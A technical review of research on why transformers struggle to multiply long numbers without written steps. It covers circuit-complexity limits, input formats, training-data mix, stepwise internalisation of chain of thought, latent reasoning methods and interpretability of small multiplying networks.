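Precision matters more for multiplication than for addition. A transformer of constant depth can add two numbers of any length even if each of its internal numbers has a fixed number of bits. But Feng and colleagues proved that to multiply them, its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial, because multiplication involves counting. In 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, the middle digit is 3, the number of 1s in 1011. With enough zeros between the digits to keep the columns apart, the same method counts the 1s in a string of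 any length. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without threshold gates cannot do that, and transformers with fixed precision are no more powerful than those circuits.

The effect also appeared when Feng and colleagues trained networks of three and five layers on 51.2 million problems, using either 32-bit numbers or bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. On decimal products, networks using bfloat16 did clearly worse than those using 32-bit numbers, at three digits per factor for the three-layer networks and at four digits for the five-layer networks. Bfloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, while the middle column of a 4 × 4 problem can add up to 324. The match with the five-layer result may be a coincidence, since a network can spread a sum over several internal numbers.

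### Problems that probably do need steps

Keeping track of a long series of shuffles is harder in this respect than multiplying. Suppose five cups are in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone rearranges the cups many times. The task is to use a list of the rearrangements to work out where the ball ends up. A circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but its depth must then grow with the logarithm of the list's length. Complexity theorists believe that no threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do the task. This would follow from the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that two-input gates can solve at logarithmic depth. The conjecture was still open in August 2026.

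Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose such rearrangements. Without written steps, the networks were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing one of five positions. They did well when they wrote the arrangement after each shuffle. *Ceiling of a Task* reported a similar pattern in September 2026. Without written steps, accuracy fell to a baseline once the input became too large for the network's depth. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their steps, and steps of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

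Li and colleagues also tried to separate the two benefits of written steps, extra computation and easier targets. They trained a network to predict each intermediate result at the matching place in the input, but did not let it read these predictions back as tokens, so it had the targets without the extra passes. This was not enough for the shuffles, but it worked well for shallow networks adding a list of numbers modulo 7, a task in TC⁰, if the list was not too long. Multiplication is also in TC⁰, so intermediate targets might be enough to teach a network to multiply without writing down the steps.

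In theory, writing out steps also extends what a transformer can do. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can run any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. Because the network reads these tokens back, it only has to compute one gate at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the benefit depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the steps add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few would help. If it grows linearly, a transformer can track the order of items through a series of shuffles. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The row-by-row format for multiplication uses a polynomial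 number of tokens, about 3n², but multiplication does not need the power that a polynomial number of steps provides.

A well-known impossibility result about arithmetic applies to nested expressions, not to products of long numbers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer of constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision cannot directly evaluate arbitrary arithmetic expressions, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the transformer writes out the steps, five layers of fixed width are enough. In their experiments, accuracy without steps was mostly below 60%. The numbers in these expressions are all remainders modulo a prime, and each is a single token. With the prime 11, for instance, 7 × 8 is 1. The difficulty comes from the nested brackets, which were also hard for the transformer of Saxton and colleagues.

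Squaring a number modulo a prime is in TC⁰, but complexity theorists believe that repeated squaring, in which each result is squared again, requires serial steps. In experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers had difficulty learning repeated squaring directly. If the network writes down each square, a single layer is enough in principle.

### How far the theory applies to real networks

A transformer's failure to multiply directly does not prove that multiplication needs serial steps, but it also does not follow that the network should have succeeded. The theorems describe what happens as the numbers grow arbitrarily long, so we cannot use them to determine whether 12 layers are enough for a 4 × 4 problem. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, for small inputs, a transformer might also solve problems outside TC⁰.

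The distance from practice can be enormous. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues from 2024, which rules out direct answers without relying on any unproved conjecture. A transformer of L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if

H·d·p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where H is the number of attention heads (units that each carry out one attention operation) in a layer, d the size of each head, p the precision in bits and n the length of the prompt. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 12 heads of size 64 in each, so with 32-bit numbers the left side is 24,576. The theorem would then apply only to prompts whose length is a number with more than a quadrillion digits.

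Direct answering also differs slightly from the setting of the proofs, which usually treat the answer as a single output. A network that multiplies writes several digits and takes each one back as input, but it can't use these tokens to record intermediate steps.

The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* predicts from the theory that written steps make no difference, or even do harm, on language benchmarks whose tasks fall within TC⁰. This reasoning does not carry over to what a network can learn, because multiplication also lies in TC⁰, yet written steps took GPT-2 Small from almost complete failure to 100%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, make the same distinction for numbers longer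 than those in training. They attribute failures there to the task's structure, the training data and the way the network encodes positions, rather than to any limit on what a transformer can represent.

### One network, four ways of writing the problem

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a transformer of GPT-2 Small's size from random weights. They used 300,000 problems and went through them 300 times. They chose the length of each factor at random between one and five digits, so only about 12,000 of the problems were 5 × 5, out of 8.1 billion possible ones. A space before every digit made each digit a separate token. The network always answered directly, in one of four formats, shown here for 73,866 × 1001 = 73,939,866:

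| Format | Factors | Product as written | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73866 × 1001 | 73939866 | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Zero-padded | 73866 × 01001 | 0073939866 | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Reversed product | 73866 × 1001 | 66893937 | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Both | 73866 × 01001 | 6689393700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Padding adds at most one zero to the product in a 5 × 5 problem, because both factors already have five digits. The rise from 1% to 59% must therefore come from padding the shorter problems in the training data. Without padding, the positions of the multiplication sign and the digits vary with the lengths of the factors. Padding gives each decimal place a fixed position, so what the network learns from 73866 × 00007 also applies to the last digit of 73866 × 41207.

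Shen and colleagues then raised the maximum length to 15 digits, keeping both changes and the same number of training problems. Accuracy was at least 99% for every combination of lengths up to 12 × 12, and 84% for 15 × 15. Only about 1,300 of the training problems were 15 × 15, so the network cannot have reached 84% by memorising answers. They tested each combination on 100 problems, so the 84% is uncertain by about seven percentage points.

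With a maximum of 20 digits, the method failed on short numbers as well as long ones. Accuracy fell to 81% for 4 × 4 and 12% for 4 × 5, sizes the network had multiplied without error when the maximum was 15. Shen and colleagues had not tuned their settings, and they suggest that more data, a different mix of lengths or a better learning rate might help.

The share of easy problems turned out to be critical. In another experiment, with padding, reversal and up to ten digits, Shen and colleagues made one-digit factors rarer. The percentages in the left column follow from the sampling weights they used:

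| Problems with a one-digit factor | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100% | 94% |
| 8% | 100% | 97% |
| 4% | 97% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Reversal and padding are not enough by themselves, since without one-digit factors the network got only 63% right even on 2 × 2 problems, which it had seen in training.

One-digit factors are most useful when the network can connect them with the longer problems. Shen and colleagues tested this without padding, on reversed products of up to five digits. When they cut the second factor to its last digit in a third of the problems, accuracy on 5 × 5 was 17%. In another version, they kept both factors complete and used a different sign to mean "multiply by the last digit only". For 65,125 and 15,306, the answer was 65,125 × 6 = 390,750. Accuracy on 5 × 5 rose to 98%. Both versions taught the same partial products, but the second presented them as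 part of a full-length problem. The network learned an intermediate result as a separate question and did not have to write it out when it multiplied. The method failed when the maximum length was six digits, with zero accuracy on 6 × 6.

MathGLM, which Yang and colleagues also presented in 2023, has two billion parameters, about 16 times as many. It did better than GPT-4 on arithmetic but still made mistakes even on five-digit numbers, as Shen and colleagues note. It was trained to calculate step by step, so its results don't measure direct answering alone.

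### Which digits go wrong

The following year, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, examined the errors digit by digit. They started with a transformer of only one layer, multiplied five-digit numbers, and controlled how many digits of the multiplier could differ from zero. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each decimal place of the reversed product, with place 0 for the units:

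| Place | Multiplier like 00004 | Multiplier like 30004 | Any five-digit multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 100 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 34.4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 42.5 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 96.2 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 99.8 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 100 | 99.8 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Whole answer | 99.3 | 22.0 | 0 |

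A multiplier like 30004 has two partial products, which overlap only in places 4 and 5, and accuracy collapsed in those places. The network could multiply by one digit and handle the carries, but it could not add partial products that share a column. When all five digits of the multiplier could vary, accuracy in places 2 to 7 was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Qiu and colleagues made three changes: they reversed the product, added layers and included more easy problems, in which only one digit of the multiplier differed from zero. No single change was enough. Reversal or easy problems alone left accuracy at 0%, and more layers alone brought it to 1.6%. More layers with reversal gave 8.7%, more layers with easy problems 64.9%, and all three together 99.9%, on a million test problems that the network had not seen in training. They also varied the depth, apparently with the easy problems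 included, since the 64.9% appears again at eight layers:

| Layers | Ordinary order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% for all three changes matches the result for 12 layers, not eight, so comparing one combination with the next may not isolate the effect of each change. The table by depth is fairer. In that table, a four-layer network using reversed order did better than a 12-layer network using ordinary order, so reversal makes up for a lot of depth.

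Accuracy also fell when there were too many easy problems, so they had to be mixed in the right proportion. When Qiu and colleagues trained a network only on hard problems, it did badly on multiplication by a single digit as well, and had not learned the basic rules from the harder task.

The order in which a network learns to multiply by one digit may explain why. The one-layer transformer first became accurate on digit products that neither produce nor receive a carry. It then learned to recognise which products produce a carry, then to add the carry to the next digit, and finally to handle cases where an incoming carry produces another. Each skill depends on the ones before it, and a network trained only on full-length problems gets little useful feedback on the early skills.

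### Why other networks fail on the same task

These successes seem to contradict reports that transformers cannot learn to multiply four-digit numbers. The closest comparison is between Shen and colleagues' network, which scored 100%, and Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, which failed to multiply five-digit numbers. The two networks were about the same size, and both wrote the product in reversed order. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 five-digit problems, more than 60 times as many as Shen and colleagues. Depth, digit order and the number of examples therefore cannot explain the difference in results.

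The most obvious remaining difference is whether the training data included easy problems. Deng and colleagues trained on one problem size at a time, so their 5 × 5 data contained no short factors. Shen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both varied the share of easy problems and found that direct answering failed without them. This is good evidence that easy problems matter, although it comes from experiments with other data and settings. A more direct test would add easy problems to the data on which GPT-2 Small failed and change nothing else.

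The small transformer of Bai and colleagues, which got under 1% on 4 × 4 problems, is harder to compare. It was trained on a tenth as many problems as GPT-2 Small, all of them 4 × 4. Its failure could be due to too few layers, too little data or the lack of easy problems. Qiu and colleagues found that going from two layers to four could raise accuracy from 33.6% to 97.4%, but their training data included easy problems, and the extra layers might help much less without them.

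Training time and the number of examples are the least explored factors. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept both constant. Qiu and colleagues describe a single training schedule of 2,000 updates with 64 problems each, or 128,000 problems in total. That is surprisingly few for such a high score and a small fraction of the 51.2 million that Feng and colleagues used in 2024. For addition, Nogueira and colleagues found that most of the differences between formats disappeared after ten million examples. The same might happen with multiplication, but neither Shen and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested this. Longer training is unlikely to be enough by itself, at least on a limited set of problems. The network trained without one-digit factors went through its 300,000 problems 300 times and still got every 5 × 5 test problem wrong.

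The claim that transformers cannot learn 4 × 4 multiplication is therefore true only of particular networks trained in particular ways. The middle digits of the answer are probably the usual obstacle, because getting one digit product right there hardly improves the network's prediction. In 73866 × 00007, each digit of the answer depends on only one digit product and a carry. A network can learn these partial products first and then only has to learn to add them. Easy problems give it some of the same help as written steps, even though its answers never contain those steps.

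## Removing the written steps during training

A network can learn partial products from easy problems without ever writing them down. Another approach is to train the network on written steps and then remove the steps. A transformer can in principle multiply directly, so it may need the steps only while it is learning.

Yuntian Deng and Stuart Shieber tested this idea with two groups of colleagues, in 2023 and 2024. They call the result implicit chain of thought, or internalised steps, meaning that the network was trained on the steps but answers without writing them.

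### Copying a teacher's hidden states

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher network that had learned to write out its steps. As the teacher writes, every layer produces a hidden state, the list of numbers described earlier, for each token. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and writes 75 step tokens for a 5 × 5 problem, counting an end marker, so it produces 1,800 hidden states for these steps.

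The method keeps only 24 of these states, one from each layer. It takes the first layer's state at the first step token, the second layer's state about three tokens later, and so on, up to the last layer's state at the last step token. States further along this diagonal should contain more of the finished calculation.

A student network first learned to produce the answer from the problem and the 24 states. A second network, the emulator, then learned to predict those states from the problem alone, one in each of its layers. Finally, Deng and colleagues connected the emulator to the student and trained the pair on answers only, which left it free to depart from the teacher's method. The finished pair works without the teacher. These are its exact-match scores:

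| Network | Problem size | Answers only | Copied states | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 4 × 4 | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 × 5 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 4 × 4 | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 × 5 | 2% | 96% | 100% |

The pair ran at about 70% of the speed of direct answering, while writing out the steps ran at about 15%.

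Accuracy depended on which of the teacher's states the emulator had to predict. On 4 × 4 problems, GPT-2 Small reached 100% on the validation set with the diagonal states, but only 29.9% with the states of all layers at the first step token. The lower score was about the same as from training on answers alone, presumably because the teacher had calculated very little by that point.

In 2024, GPT-2 Small multiplied 9-digit numbers without writing any steps, so its earlier failure at 5 × 5 must have come from the training method. One likely cause is that the emulator had to fit the whole calculation into the hidden states of a single token, the last one of the problem. Deng and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the network had too few layers for the intermediate calculations. This seemed to fit, because each of its 12 layers had to cover about four step tokens at 4 × 4 but almost seven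 at 5 × 5, while GPT-2 Medium's layers had to cover only about three.

### Removing one token at a time

The 2024 method, stepwise internalisation, needs no teacher or emulator. Deng and colleagues trained a single network to write its steps, then deleted the steps from its training text, starting at the beginning. For 12 × 34, with all numbers in reversed order, the network always receives 21 × 43 and has to produce the following:

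| Stage | Steps still in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the network has to write the 4 of 48 without first writing the 8. From stage 2 onwards, both digits of the first row are missing, and the network has to account for 48 in the answer without writing it. Each stage adds only a little to what the network must do internally, and the network can still use the remaining written steps.

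In symbols, let x be the problem, z₁ to zₘ the step tokens and y the answer. Training starts by minimising the loss

−log P(z₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

which is low when the network gives the correct steps and answer a high probability. After the removal of s tokens, the loss is

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

When s reaches m, this becomes −log P(y | x), the same loss as in training on answers alone. But by then the network can already multiply, so training only has to preserve that ability.

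The number of removed tokens grows steadily with the number of updates t:

s(t) = ⌊Δ·t / T⌋

T is the number of updates in one pass through the training data, and Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8. With 808,000 problems in batches of 32, they removed one token about every 3,200 updates. Removing all 246 step tokens of a 9 × 9 problem takes 31 passes through the data.

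Every removal changes the loss abruptly, which can destabilise training. The optimiser, which adjusts the network's parameters, sizes its adjustments partly from a running record of earlier ones. This record is out of date after a removal, so Deng and colleagues erased it each time. They also occasionally removed extra tokens at random, to give the network early practice at the next stage. The number of extra tokens, o, has a probability proportional to e^(−4o), so it is zero about 98% of the time.

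### Results on multiplication

GPT-2 Small reached 100% accuracy at 4 × 4, 95% at both 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and 99% at 9 × 9, without writing any steps. At 9 × 9 it was about 11 times faster than the version that wrote them. The 246 step tokens far outnumber the network's 12 layers, so it must be doing many steps at the same time. Bai and colleagues trained a much smaller network in the same way to study how it works, and found that two layers are enough at 4 × 4. Large language models are much worse at this without special training. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), even frontier models could not multiply five-digit numbers when they could not write out steps.

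The training is fragile. At 7 × 7, Deng and colleagues took away one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result at 7 × 7 |
|---|---|
| No random extra removal | Accuracy fell to zero after about 50 tokens and did not recover |
| No reset of the optimiser | Accuracy fell to zero after about 100 tokens and did not recover |
| 16 tokens removed per pass | Training failed |
| Steps removed from the end | Much lower accuracy |

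Even the full method briefly dropped to zero accuracy before recovering. Deng and colleagues suspect that the order of removal matters because the network can spread the computation of the early steps over all the tokens of the problem. The last steps depend on earlier ones, so if they are removed first, the network has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer.

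Success also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Deng and colleagues show two 9 × 9 runs that differed only in the seed. One learned to multiply without steps and the other failed, although both used the standard rate of eight tokens per pass. The method can therefore reach 99%, but a single run may not reach it. Variation between runs may also explain why 5 × 5 scored lower than 9 × 9. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code they released with the paper, lists the 5 × 5 model at 100%.

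At 11 × 11, the network failed when all the written steps were removed. With only some of them removed, it got more than 70% of the problems right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. Deng and colleagues also tried a format that adds the rows in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. This shortens the chain of additions, but the network got 95% of problems right at 9 × 9 and also failed at 11 × 11.

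### The 20-digit result

In July 2024, two months after the paper, Deng announced a public demonstration in which a 12-layer GPT-2 multiplied 20-digit numbers directly with 99.5% accuracy. In an October 2025 talk, *Implicit Chain-of-Thought*, Deng gave the figure as "up to 99.5%". Neither the announcement nor the talk included the number of test problems or the length of the training, so the figure is weaker evidence than the results in the paper, although anyone can try the model.

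The result is surprising after the failure at 11 × 11, since the steps for a 20 × 20 problem take about 1,214 tokens, and removing eight tokens per pass would take about 150 passes through the data. For the paper, Deng and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem size, but according to the notes to *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, they trained the demonstration model on numbers of different lengths together. Its training data therefore included easier problems, which had made the difference between success and failure in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The model may have succeeded because it had both the easier problems and the gradual removal of steps. Training it again on only 20-digit numbers would show how much the shorter ones contributed.

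### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that internalisation can work, though for parity instead of multiplication. As in the work of Wies and colleagues, the network must find the parity of k bits in a string of n and learn which bits count. Without intermediate targets, the usual training methods, which follow slightly inaccurate gradients, cannot do noticeably better than guessing with a polynomial number of examples and updates. The paper shows that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples if the steps are included at first and then removed, after which it answers in a single pass.

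The steps again combine the bits pair by pair, forming a tree with several levels. Huang and colleagues removed a whole level at a time, and each layer of the network took over one level. For 16 bits this takes four stages, while removing the 15 intermediate values one by one would take 15. A four-layer network trained this way reached 100% accuracy when 16 of the 30 bits were relevant.

The proof supports the idea that a network may need steps to learn a task it can later do without them. However, it relies on a simplified transformer in which Huang and colleagues set by hand which layer handles which level. They also replaced the deleted steps with blanks instead of shortening the text, so the network kept extra positions to calculate in, which GPT-2 Small did not have when it multiplied.

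Removing the steps in larger pieces could greatly reduce the compute needed to train on long products. Removing 16 tokens per pass was already too fast at 7 × 7, but those tokens were removed row by row. All the values at one level of the parity tree are independent, so a single layer can compute them together. A fair test on multiplication would remove groups of steps that a layer can do in parallel, such as all the partial products.

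### Why word problems are harder to internalise

Deng and colleagues used both methods on GSM8K, the school word problems mentioned earlier. They expanded its training set to 378,000 problems with the help of GPT-4. The last column gives the share of the gap between answer-only training and written steps that stepwise internalisation closed:

| Model | Answers only | Copied states | Stepwise internalisation | Written steps | Gap closed |
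|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | – | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | – | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Mistral's 51% was a good score for a model that wrote no steps, since GPT-4 got 44% in 2023 when it had to answer directly. But a large part of the gap remained in every model here, whereas on multiplication it closed almost completely.

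One reason is probably that the steps of a word problem often have to be done in order. In one training example, Tom buys games for $200, their value triples, and he sells 40% of them. The first step is 200 × 3 = 600, and the second, 600 × 0.4 = 240, uses that result. In a long multiplication, by contrast, the network can compute all the digit products at once.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) provides some direct evidence using probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states. In a model with internalised steps, the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers. They appeared later in longer problems, with the second result emerging around layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, no layers were left for the last two steps.

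Depth cannot be the whole explanation, though. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and closed 61% of its gap, while Phi-3 has 32 and closed only 7%. Deng and colleagues do not explain the Phi-3 result, but they limited every run to 24 hours on one graphics processor, so the larger models may have had too little training.

Word problems also allow different steps for the same question. If someone has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the total can be written as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. This was a problem for the 2023 method because an emulator trained to predict a single hidden state will settle on the average of the two, which matches neither solution. When Deng and colleagues had the emulator select from several candidate states, GPT-2 Small's accuracy on validation problems rose from 11.2% to 20.2%. This change was unnecessary for multiplication because the program that generates the data always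 writes the same steps for the same problem.

Stepwise internalisation may have a similar difficulty. Once the opening "30" is removed, the network can no longer determine whether the text should continue with "+ 25" or "+ 30". In multiplication, the first token removed is always the units digit of the first row, so the network has to internalise the same operation in every problem. In word problems, the first token could be any quantity in the story, and the network has to identify the required operations before it can do any of them internally.

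### More passes without text

If a network runs out of layers, it could go through them several times without writing anything in between. This is the idea behind Coconut, the method of *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). At the end of a pass, Coconut feeds the last layer's hidden state straight back in as the next input, instead of a written token. Training begins with written steps and replaces them with these hidden steps in stages. The GSM8K results for GPT-2 were:

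| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 34.1% |
| Stepwise internalisation (Deng and colleagues' figure) | 30.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens for the hidden steps | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with no hidden steps | 21.6% |
| Answers only | 16.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% |

The hidden steps raised scores by about ten points more than blank tokens did, which suggests that building on earlier results helps with word problems. But without the gradual replacement of written steps, Coconut did slightly worse than a network trained on answers alone, so the extra passes helped only a network that had first learned from written steps.

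Coconut still scored almost nine points lower than written steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same gap, with 34.2% against 42.0%. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), accuracy stayed between 31% and 33.5% with 6 to 21 hidden steps. More hidden steps should have closed the gap if the network's only problem were too few passes.

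A likely reason is that the networks do not learn to use most of their hidden steps. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tests a related model, which can switch between written and hidden steps, on problems it had solved with hidden steps. Replacing the hidden states with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, but replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size lowered it by only 9.5 points. The model's answers therefore seem to depend little on the exact contents of these states. Almost all the useful work took place in the first hidden step.

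Removing the written steps can also raise accuracy. On ProsQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-2 scored 77.5% with written steps and 97.0% with Coconut. Most of that gain came from removing the steps gradually, since the same training stages gave 95.5% with no hidden steps and 96.6% with blank tokens.

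## What successful networks compute inside

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, but its accuracy does not show whether it internally computes the column totals and carries of the school method or uses another method. Researchers have examined the internals of two smaller networks that multiply four-digit numbers directly, and both compute something close to those totals and carries. General language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, seem to handle small numbers differently.

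### Ways of looking inside

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads take weighted averages over the tokens so far, and then a feed-forward part transforms each token's hidden state separately. Researchers can read off the weights in a head's average, called its attention pattern, to see which tokens the head draws on. The pattern doesn't show what information the head takes from those tokens or whether the network uses the result.

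A researcher can use a probe to test whether a network computes the total of a column, such as the 116 in column 3 of 4821 × 7396. The researcher runs the network on many problems, records the hidden state just before the network writes that column's digit, and fits a simple formula that predicts the total from the state. If the formula also works on new problems, the state contains the total in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that probes do not always find features that affect the output. If the formula fails, the state may still contain the total in a form that the formula cannot capture.

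Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researcher runs the network on two problems, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and runs the remaining layers. Suppose a column's digit products add up to 64 in both problems, but the incoming carry is 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The network should output the 4 of 74 in the first problem and the 9 of 69 in the second. If copying part of the hidden state from the second run into the first changes the 4 to a 9, that part affects the answer as a carry would. This does not show how the network computed the carry, and the copied part may contain other information that differs between the two problems. If the digit stays the same, the network may store the carry in more than one place.

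### A two-layer network that multiplies

Bai and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which gradually removing written steps works and training on answers alone fails. They settled on 4 × 4 problems and a network with two layers of four attention heads each. They trained two such networks from random weights on the same 80,800 problems, with the digits of every number reversed. For one network, they gradually removed the written steps, and it solved all 1,000 test problems after 13 passes through the data. They trained the other on answers alone, and its accuracy stayed at about 1%, even after 60 passes.

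When Bai and colleagues trained a network with 12 layers and eight heads on answers alone, it also got about 1%, so a lack of depth does not explain the failure. The basic design does not explain it either, because the successful network had the same architecture as the smaller one that failed and differed only in the weights that training had produced. This conflicts with *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the work, which attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

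To compare the two networks, Bai and colleagues looked for the column total, which is the column sum plus the incoming carry:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

This total determines both the answer digit and the next carry, so a network that has computed ĉ₃ needs nothing else from columns 0 to 3.

To test which input digits affect which answer digits, they first replaced one input digit at random and measured how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for every pair of positions. In a correct calculation, an input digit in place i can affect only the answer digits in place i and further left. The digit products in a column have the largest effect on that column's answer digit, while products from further right affect it only through carries. The successful network showed this pattern, but the network trained on answers alone lacked some of the links between the lower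 input digits and the middle of the answer.

Bai and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the hidden state in the second layer, after attention but before the feed-forward part, to predict the column totals in places 2 to 6. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network. Its attention heads had therefore already gathered most of the information needed for a column total, and the last feed-forward part only had to turn this into a digit.

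### How two layers collect the digit products

The attention patterns suggest how the network does this with only two layers. In the first layer, each head attends to only two digits at a time, usually one from each factor. It does this at the positions where the network writes the answer and at earlier ones, where the network is still reading the second factor. The hidden state at each of these positions then holds information about a pair of digits, which the second layer can fetch later.

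Bai and colleagues traced this for the hundreds digit, c₂. In reversed order, the problem 4821 × 7396 reads 1284 × 6937, and the digit pairs are as follows:

| Position where the first layer stores the pair | Digits it draws on | Their product |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the second factor (6) | 8 and 6 | 48 |
| Third digit of the second factor (3) | 2 and 9 | 18 |
| Third digit of the second factor (3) | 1 and 3 | 3 |
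| First digit of the answer (6) | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| First digit of the answer (6) | 1 and 9 | 9 |

When the network is about to write c₂, two heads in the second layer draw on all three positions. The products 48, 18 and 3 belong to the hundreds column and add up to 69. The products 12 and 9 belong to the tens column and add up to 21, which gives a carry of 2. The hundreds column therefore totals 71, and the network should write 1.

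The units-column product, 1 × 6, is missing from the table. It can affect c₂ only through two successive carries, and here it makes no difference. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network either reuses the two digits from other pairs or picks up the 1 through a weak link in the second layer.

Bai and colleagues could reconstruct similar trees for all eight answer digits. This explains how a network with two layers can handle sixteen pairwise digit products, since the first layer collects many pairs at different positions and the second only has to combine them. The explanation rests mainly on attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. Bai and colleagues did not patch the stored pairs to see whether the answer changed as expected, so the evidence that the network uses these positions is indirect.

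The heads themselves don't multiply. A head that gives the weight α to one digit and the rest to another outputs

α·A + (1 − α)·B

where A and B are lists of numbers that stand for the two digits. Plotted for all hundred digit pairs, these outputs can form ten clusters of ten points, with the same shape inside each cluster as between the clusters. The position of a point identifies the pair, such as 8 and 6. Turning the pair into 48 is presumably the work of the feed-forward parts.

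### Ten digits on a prism

Bai and colleagues also plotted the network's final hidden states for c₂, just before it writes that digit, along the three directions in which they vary most. The ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Each digit is directly across from the one that differs from it by 5, as 2 is from 7. A digit's place on the prism reflects whether it is even or odd and its remainder after division by 5, which together determine the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit with remainder 2.

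Six functions of the digit n describe the arrangement: a constant, a sine and a cosine with period 10, a sine and a cosine with period 5, and a function that alternates between +1 and −1. In the median case, they account for 99% of the variation in the final hidden states and 84% in the network's input representation of the digits. The same functions would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random values, so the 99% is strong evidence of a regular arrangement and the 84% is weaker evidence. The network trained on answers alone showed no obvious pattern.

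### The order in which networks learn the digits

The network trained on answers alone learned part of the task. Its error on c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell to nearly zero almost at once, and c₂ followed later. The error on c₃ to c₆ stopped falling long before these digits were right. The network got 81% of all digits right, and therefore at least 62% of these four, which is too many for it to have been guessing all four at random. Further training did not help, although only these digits were left to improve. The 12-layer network stalled in the same way.

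General language models trained further on multiplication also learn the outer digits first. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for digits at both ends of the answer but dropped to about 10% in the middle, most clearly for the longer numbers. Ten times as much training data did not remove the dip.

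Even multiplication by a single digit shows some of this pattern. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a six-layer transformer to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by one digit. It learned the units digit early and the other digits in order from the leading digit down.

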